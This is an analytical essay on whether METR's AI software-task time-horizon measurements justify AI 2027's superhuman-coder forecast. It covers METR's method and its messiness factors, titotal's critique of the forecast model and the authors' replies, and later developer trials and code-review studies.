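# Do METR's software-task time horizons justify AI 2027's superhuman-coder forecast?

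## March 2025: what METR measured, and its own test for messy tasks

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 it published a measure of AI ability called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. On METR's tasks, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that includes dates.

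An early milestone in that scenario is the superhuman coder (SC). AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines it as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The fuller definition in AI 2027 sets the speed at 30 times that of the company's best engineer and covers the fields of expertise of all its researchers, but excludes choosing which experiments to run. One of the forecast's methods extends METR's trend until it reaches such a system. The forecasters wrote that they "heavily draw" on METR's report for this method.

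Forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive from METR's chart requires three assumptions: the trend on METR's test tasks will continue, it will carry over to the everyday work of engineers at an AI company, and some particular time horizon amounts to a superhuman coder. Without the third assumption, the trend can't be used to estimate a date.

### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three sets for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. One of the shortest HCAST tasks is looking up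 a fact on Wikipedia, a 56-minute task is writing a script to convert data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is writing custom graphics-card code to make a trading simulator about 30 times faster. The last seven are the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, which take eight hours each.

METR timed people to measure the length of its tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same computing environment as the AIs, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. The paper draws on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable successful attempt. They set the length of RE-Bench tasks at eight hours and counted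 an AI as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried the tasks, about eight times each, mostly through a simple program that let them run Python and shell commands. Success fell as human time rose, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the decline for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

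Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the March 2025 paper, at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. On this curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t) raised to the power β, where h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and 59 minutes is about four times 15, so β for this model must be close to 1 and the odds are roughly h/t. The model's chance of success is therefore about 67% on a half-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

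Across models, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, because the curve relating success to task length is shallow. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for an AI, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks, where the hard cases are rare. The 80% horizon is also less of a separate measurement than it looks, since two parameters fix the entire curve. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that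 a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks.

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the 50% horizon on each model's release date. They found that the 50% horizon doubles every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. If the trend continues unchanged, the 50% horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031, with 80% confidence. The models from 2024 and early 2025 followed a steeper trend, though there were only six of them. That trend gives a 50% probability that the one-month horizon arrives in 2027 or early 2028. Fitting only the recent models therefore moves the forecast about two years earlier.

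A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI takes, so the "much faster and cheaper" half of the SC definition needs separate evidence. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which is still short of the 30 times that the definition requires. In the 2025 paper, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would be paid for the same job.

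### Sixteen kinds of mess

While reading transcripts, METR's staff noticed that agents did worse when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information. When told that a local file documented an interface, agents typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file only after an error. Such conditions are much more common in real work than in benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues called these features "messiness" and listed 16 that they thought were both typical of real tasks and likely to affect an AI's performance.

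| Factor | What counts as present |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task comes from, or stands for, a real end-to-end job that nobody has simplified |
| Limited resource | Success depends on spending something one-off wisely, such as a few queries to a checker |
| Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner has over a 20% chance of an early error that permanently lowers the possible score |
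| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A person has to judge part of the result |
| Implicit requirements | The result must serve its obvious purpose as well as the stated conditions, and the scoring checks this |
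| Unclear scoring | Hidden information about the scoring leaves the best course of action uncertain |
| Exploitable weakness | An opponent takes advantage of poor play |
| No means of checking | The task offers no way to verify an answer midway |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others, or run several live processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent must alter part of itself or make itself a new tool |
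| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not know beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint is a main source of the difficulty |

Two contractors and one researcher marked which factors were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the number present was the task's messiness score. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Some factors can hardly have varied, because every task in the suite had an automatic scoring function and none involved other autonomous agents.

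The team then compared the success rate on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8.1% lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for length (R² = 0.251). It is unclear whether the 8.1% is in percentage points or a proportion, because the paper defines the gap between actual and predicted success as a difference in one place and as a ratio in another. Either way, the figure is a rough linear description of the low end of the messiness scale. Extrapolating from the mean score of 3.2 to a score of 12 would give a drop of around 70%, but there is no data to test this.

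The rate of improvement matters more for a forecast, and METR found no sign that models improved more slowly on the messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the more and less messy groups. The messier group started lower and stayed lower, but it did not plateau. Kwa and colleagues compared only success rates and did not compute a doubling time for each group. But on a logistic curve, an equal gain in points from a lower start is, if anything, the larger improvement. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, compared with a little over five for going from 30% to 70%.

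The comparison is weaker than it sounds, though, because messy tasks in the suite also tend to be long. Very few short tasks scored high for messiness, so the "messier" tasks of under an hour were probably not very messy. Kwa and colleagues also note that they chose the messiness factors partly because models at the time struggled with them, which makes the penalty an unreliable guide to models released much later.

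In one small experiment, METR took a task about finding a fact in a folder of papers, scrambled the file and folder names, and stopped saying which report to look in. Human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original prompt had named an "AR report" whose actual title was slightly different, and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. This is a single task, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever slows people down will hurt an AI in proportion.

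### Two checks on real code

Kwa and colleagues repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of problems from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. Horizons again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR doubts the faster figure because the human times in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' guesses, and the guesses for easy problems are too low. When METR timed four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Guesses that are too low for easy problems make weak models look weaker than they were, so the trend is too steep. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 does slightly better on SWE-bench Verified.

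The replication supports exponential growth on tasks that METR did not write. It provides much less evidence about messy tasks, because the problems in SWE-bench Verified were filtered to be well specified and checkable by a program.

The pull-request test came closer to ordinary work. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base. METR took five issues that its own staff had needed to fix and gave them to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). It also gave some of the issues to outside contractors similar to those who had timed the HCAST tasks. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One contractor spent 81 minutes on a fix that took a maintainer five minutes. Another spent 113 minutes on a 20-minute issue and received a quarter of the marks.

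The models' success rates fitted the curves from METR's main suite when METR measured task length by contractors' times, but fell far below the curves when it used maintainers' times. The easiest issue for maintainers, adding simple comments across ten Python files, took them under five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 runs. Contractors often had trouble because they did not know the tools, whereas the models could use the tools but had trouble navigating the larger code base.

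This matters for the superhuman coder, which is measured against the company's best engineer, somebody with as much context as anyone. If the ratio of between five and 18 held generally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would correspond to between three and 12 minutes of an insider's time. Arguably the ratio shrinks on longer jobs, since some of the time spent learning a code base doesn't recur. The 20-minute issue did show a smaller gap than the five-minute ones, but a handful of issues is far too few to settle that.

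### Level and growth rate

Messiness could make benchmark results a poor guide to real work in two ways, with very different consequences for a forecast date. Suppose an AI's time horizon on real engineering is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. The doubling time is then the same for both, and real work lags the benchmark by a constant 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. If the fraction instead shrinks as tasks get longer, say from a tenth today to a fiftieth in a few years, the horizon on real work also grows more slowly, and the lag keeps increasing. Both effects can occur together.

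Kwa and colleagues calculate that an error in the doubling time would shift the forecast much more than a proportional error in the current horizon. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, a one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at their estimated doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8.

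METR found that models performed worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, though none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. This counts against the strong form of the objection, that AI progress is confined to tidy problems and stalls on tasks with any mess. It doesn't show how fast models improve on work that would score 12. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their checks to catch large differences in trend, and that the trend could still be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

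A lower time horizon would also matter for AI 2027's forecast. METR argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, AI agents would within a decade handle many software tasks that take people days or weeks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, an error that size shifts the date by about two years, which is minor over a decade but is most of the time between a 2025 forecast and 2027. At the same rate, the gap between contractors and maintainers alone, taken at face value, would add a delay of 16 to 29 months.

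### Statistical checks from 2026

Both the level and the growth rate of the time horizons depend on the human completion times, which the original analysis treats as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), varies those times to allow for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks whose times METR had to estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

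The slope of the line should be more reliable than its height. If METR picked tasks that were easy for their length, or timed slow people, every model's horizon rises together and the line moves up without tilting. An error tilts the line only if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible error of this kind, that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data from METR. It would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and affect recent models more than old ones.

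A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's later data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AIs, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. The linear assumption is about right for most task lengths, but difficulty is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The refit changed the estimates most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era.

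Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon, the points, suitably rescaled, fell almost exactly on METR's original ones, so the flat stretch does not account for the growth. The problem is interpreting that growth in human hours, and it gets worse for longer tasks. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising with task length along the same straight line beyond that. The next stretch could be flat, in which case horizons would shoot up with little real gain in ability, or it could be steep.

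The past trend is also a weak guide to how it will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the same data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts for the years ahead differed widely. More data of the same kind will not easily show which curve is right, because the tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, citing a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "getting harder to measure".

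## April to December 2025: the AI 2027 model, titotal's critique and the reply

AI 2027's timelines forecast, published in April 2025, divided the probability among three growth curves, and the fastest became the most disputed part of the model. When past data fit several curves about equally well, a forecaster has to choose among them on other grounds. Most of the numbers came from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed more cautious estimates.

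### Extending METR's trend

The simpler of the forecast's two methods, "time horizon extension", estimates when the 80% horizon on METR's tasks will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It then adds time for the AI to become cheap and fast, subtracts the lead that unreleased models have over public ones, and shortens the timeline to account for AI speeding up AI research. Each simulation draws its values from ranges. The table gives the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, with 2,000 hours in a year.

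| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Initial doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| 80% horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of slower than exponential growth | 10% | 10% |
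| Time to become cheap and fast | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of unreleased models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed of algorithmic progress with a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |
| Superhuman coder arrives | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |

The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. Its doubling time is a compromise between METR's figure of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and the roughly 3.5 months since 2024.

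Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real tasks, timed against the best engineers. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, partly because those tasks lack the messiness of real work, such as poor feedback, and partly because METR's human testers were slower than insiders. Jurkovic set a much lower bar. He reasoned that the testers themselves had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached a month.

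With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, neither requirement would be met in 2027. The time horizon would need ten doublings, or 45 months, to grow from 15 minutes to 1.5 months, and would get there around the start of 2029. Reaching ten years would take just over 16 doublings, until spring 2031. The 2027 medians therefore depend on the chance of superexponential growth and on AI speeding up its own development.

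### A curve that becomes infinite

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction A less, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − A) + T(1 − A)² + … + T(1 − A)ⁿ⁻¹ = T · (1 − (1 − A)ⁿ) / A

As n grows, (1 − A)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total time never exceeds T/A. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite at its end. If T is five months and A is 10%, ten doublings take about 33 months instead of 50, twenty take about 44 instead of 100, and the horizon becomes infinite at month 50.

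The horizon H at time t, starting from H₀, is

H = H₀ · (1 − At/T)^(log 2 / log(1 − A))

The exponent is negative, so H grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. With the forecast's T of 4.5 months, the bracket reaches zero after 45 months, around the start of 2029. Before any AI speed-ups, the curve cuts Jurkovic's wait from 45 months to 29 and Lifland's from 73 to 37.

The superexponential curve also removes most of Lifland's allowance for messy work. Raising the requirement from six months to ten years adds a little over four doublings. These take 19 months on the exponential curve but less than five on the superexponential one, where each doubling is faster than the last. The superexponential curve reaches even the top of Lifland's range, 1,200 years, only about four months after it reaches ten years, so the forecast depends little on how much harder real work is than METR's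 tasks.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which explicitly accounts for real work. It starts from the date when AI "saturates" five of METR's seven RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research by scoring 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and FutureSearch forecast saturation between September 2025 and January 2031, and Jurkovic between August 2025 and November 2026. The method then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

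| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large code bases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

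The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. With AI speed-ups included, this method gave median dates of 2028, 2027 and 2032. When the forecasters also considered factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033.

Messiness mostly falls under vague goals and missing tests. Jurkovic estimated this gap from METR's data by asking how long ago models had done as well on the less messy tasks as they now did on the messier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and seven months for longer tasks, which Jurkovic considered more representative. A separate estimate, based on how much AIs gain when they can score several attempts and keep the best, gave a gap of 12 to 24 months, though earlier progress would already have closed about half of it. Jurkovic's median of three months is lower than any of these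 figures and is based on tasks from the low end of METR's messiness scale.

FutureSearch's forecasters allowed six times as long. They noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times, so part of the agents' success may depend on frequent feedback that real projects don't provide. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* they added that even on a well-defined project, a team of agents must work out which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

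A list of gaps is only useful if it is nearly complete. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such lists have a poor record because people discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. One of AI 2027's authors accepted the warning but replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder needs. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for "anything else", which is one way to account for gaps missing from the list.

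### The case for the superexponential curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, examined the method and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment that month and at length in December. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes.

Nearly all of titotal's objections concern the mathematics and would hold even if METR's tasks perfectly represented engineering work. Only a few remarks concern clean tasks. titotal noted that METR's testers were neither top experts nor familiar with the tasks, and suggested that time horizons could miss something essential to a good researcher. Both points already appeared in METR's paper or among the gaps included in the second method.

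titotal found four arguments for the curve and thought them all weak. One was the faster progress since 2024, which could equally be a temporary boost or a new, steady exponential. Another was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. The forecasters had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training. But if older models waited longer for release, progress between them was slower than release dates suggest, which is evidence against acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew that argument.

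The remaining argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In April the forecasters had raised this only with reservations, but in December Lifland made it central. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He added that long projects repeatedly use the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at all long tasks. He admitted that the original reasoning was underdeveloped, but concluded that superexponential growth deserved a higher probability than the 45% he had given it.

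These arguments are better than the ones they replaced, but they don't establish when the acceleration starts, and a forecast for 2027 depends on that. Lifland guessed that it becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, and he acknowledged that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The April model applied the acceleration from a horizon of 15 minutes. If growth instead stays exponential until the horizon reaches a 40-hour work week, Jurkovic's requirement is met about 15 months later than on the original curve and Lifland's about 23 months later, again before accounting for AI speed-ups.

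In an update dated May 2025, Lifland let the acceleration begin at a randomly chosen horizon. This added only five months to his median under the first method, because he also raised the chance that acceleration would eventually happen to about 90%. titotal saw no justification for the delayed start. Lifland's view that the argument for acceleration is stronger for longer tasks is a justification, though he still has to choose the starting point by intuition.

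### The starting horizon and the fit to past data

The limit T/A does not depend on the starting horizon, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. A Reddit user replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035, with 2026 as the most likely year. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the difficulty of a doubling depends on the AI's existing capability. That reading is consistent with the theory, but it means the doubling time and the starting horizon can't be set separately, though the April model allowed it.

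The model's curves also fitted past data badly. The superexponential curve missed METR's historical measurements when run backward with median values, and the nominally exponential curve matched them only loosely. But when titotal fitted the superexponential formula to the data without AI speed-ups, the best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last, close to the forecasters' 4.5 months and 10%. A rival formula with the same number of parameters also matched the past data. The superexponential fit gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the rival gave a horizon of a few months.

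METR had made a similar comparison in its original paper and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. So the data up to March 2025 were at best compatible with the superexponential curve and were not a reason to prefer it.

### The assumed help from AI

Much of the misfit came from the allowance for AI speeding up AI research. In the model, AI already made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast, and this multiplier rose to 8.5 in Lifland's version by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Computing power, the other half of AI progress, kept growing at its normal pace. The allowance applied to all three growth curves, so even the one labeled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. The authors later added a note saying so.

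When titotal ran the calculation backward, the result implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. For earlier years, the multiplier fell below one, which would mean that AI help had slowed research down.

Lifland traced this to a coding error. He had meant the multiplier's excess over one to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier, which gave 3.06. Correcting the error moved the median about nine months later. The correction also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons well, although the exponential curve then fitted the earliest models worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not tested the model against past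 data before publishing it.

The correction leaves in place a large assumption about AI speed-ups. titotal found that removing them from the original second method moved Lifland's median four years later. METR's time horizons measure what an AI can do alone on a set task, so they provide no direct evidence for a speed-up multiplier of 8.5.

### Faults in the second method

The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5. They could not tell from the data alone where the curve would level off, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data and got one well below 1.5, which the curve had almost reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably replied that known solutions score 1.0, so a ceiling below that made no sense.

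They had a weaker answer to the discovery that the simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges and never the fitted curve. Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the 80% interval of the fit. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the charge because a table did list the ranges. The authors agreed they should have been clearer.

The method also shortened the doubling time to about three months at saturation, even in simulations that were supposed to be exponential. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that this was a poor way to combine the growth curves. They also conceded that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and that they had kept it because they were short of time. They left the step out of their next model. The rest of the method was a list of gaps that, as titotal observed, nobody could check against data because the technology did not exist yet.

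### The published graph and GPT-5

Many readers knew the forecast from a graph on the AI 2027 website showing a steep curve through METR's measurements toward a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal showed that the forecast's model had not produced that curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had been plotting new AI models on versions of this curve and describing the results as consistent with their prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

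Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized for the graph. They later found that its code had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. They argued that the mistake had hurt their case, because the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model and so harder for new AIs to match.

In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes. The LessWrong user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, compared this with the published curve, which reached four hours at the end of the year. To catch up, the best horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months, or almost twice if it started from 65 minutes, the top of the interval. In November METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at two hours and 42 minutes, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its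 50% horizon. Lifland accepted that progress was slower than in AI 2027 and that people could fairly judge the group by its graph.

The model itself predicted GPT-5's time horizon better than the graph did. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, when the simulation begins, the superexponential formula gives about 29 minutes at GPT-5's release date, before AI speed-ups, and a little over an hour at the end of the year. But METR's trend of doubling every seven months, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, gives a similar 26 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against the graph, but it barely helps distinguish the model's curve from steady exponential growth.

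Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt's employer, published one outside forecast made after the release. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that the time horizon will double about every 170 days for two years and that the 50% horizon will reach two weeks around the start of 2028, though it allows that growth could be slightly superexponential. Two weeks at 50% reliability is well short of even Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months at 80%.

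### Whether to use a flawed model

titotal's strongest complaint was about "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". A model should have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's measurements. They reached a superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. METR's long-term trend reached Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, while the faster trend since 2024 reached them in mid-2027 and mid-2029.

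Lifland and Kokotajlo liked the six curves but disagreed with titotal about what to do with them. People make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, whether or not they have a model. In Lifland's example, someone choosing whether to go to law school relies on a guess about the next few decades, even if they never put a number on it. He thought an explicit model plus judgment was better than judgment alone, and that publishing the model let others find its mistakes. The authors also compared the work to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare for a war without predicting one.

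The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, mostly sided with the forecasters. He accepted several technical criticisms and wanted more uncertainty in the model, but thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He thought the errors affected the dates but not the basic story. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Zvi quotes, called the critique excellent and saw it as support for his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

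The defense justifies using the model as a reason not to dismiss an early date, but it gives weaker support for the date itself. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In December 2025, AI 2027's timelines forecast gained a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

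## July 2025 to November 2026: tests on work closer to the real thing

In March 2025, the most direct evidence on whether METR's trend applies to everyday engineering came from five issues that METR's own staff had needed to fix. Over the next 20 months, METR ran larger studies with working developers, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how AI agents perform in their research teams.

### Developers with and without AI

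In July 2025 METR reported a randomized trial of AI tools on real software projects. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%.

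The tasks took about two hours each, and METR's March 2025 curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task alone. However, the curve is based on the times of contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on the staff issues. If that ratio held here, a task that took an insider two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours, and the model's chance of completing it would fall to between 3% and 9%. The slowdown is therefore compatible with METR's measurements, as long as the horizon is not taken to measure time saved for an expert.

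The result was also soon out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest. Some developers had declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand.

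Such selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial finds no saving. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer showed how much work they got done. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is exploring others, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

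### Code that passes tests

METR also examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. In August 2025 it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to merge. Typical faults were missing tests, bad formatting and poor code quality. METR estimated that fixing code that had passed the tests would take 20 to 30 minutes per task, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

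In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to merge them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, gives poor code quality and broken project conventions as the reasons. Human contributors normally revise their work after review, but the agents had no chance to, so some rejected changes may have been close to acceptable.

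A rejection rate is hard to convert into a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes regardless of task length, the share of accepted work could never exceed 50%. The 50% horizon would be close to zero, even if half an hour of repairs could make most of the rejected changes acceptable. An AI can therefore have a very short horizon based on accepted work and still save people a lot of time.

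### Longer tasks and a faster trend

METR's main measurement was changing too. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of those 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old set, and estimated the others. The new tasks also changed the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
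|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

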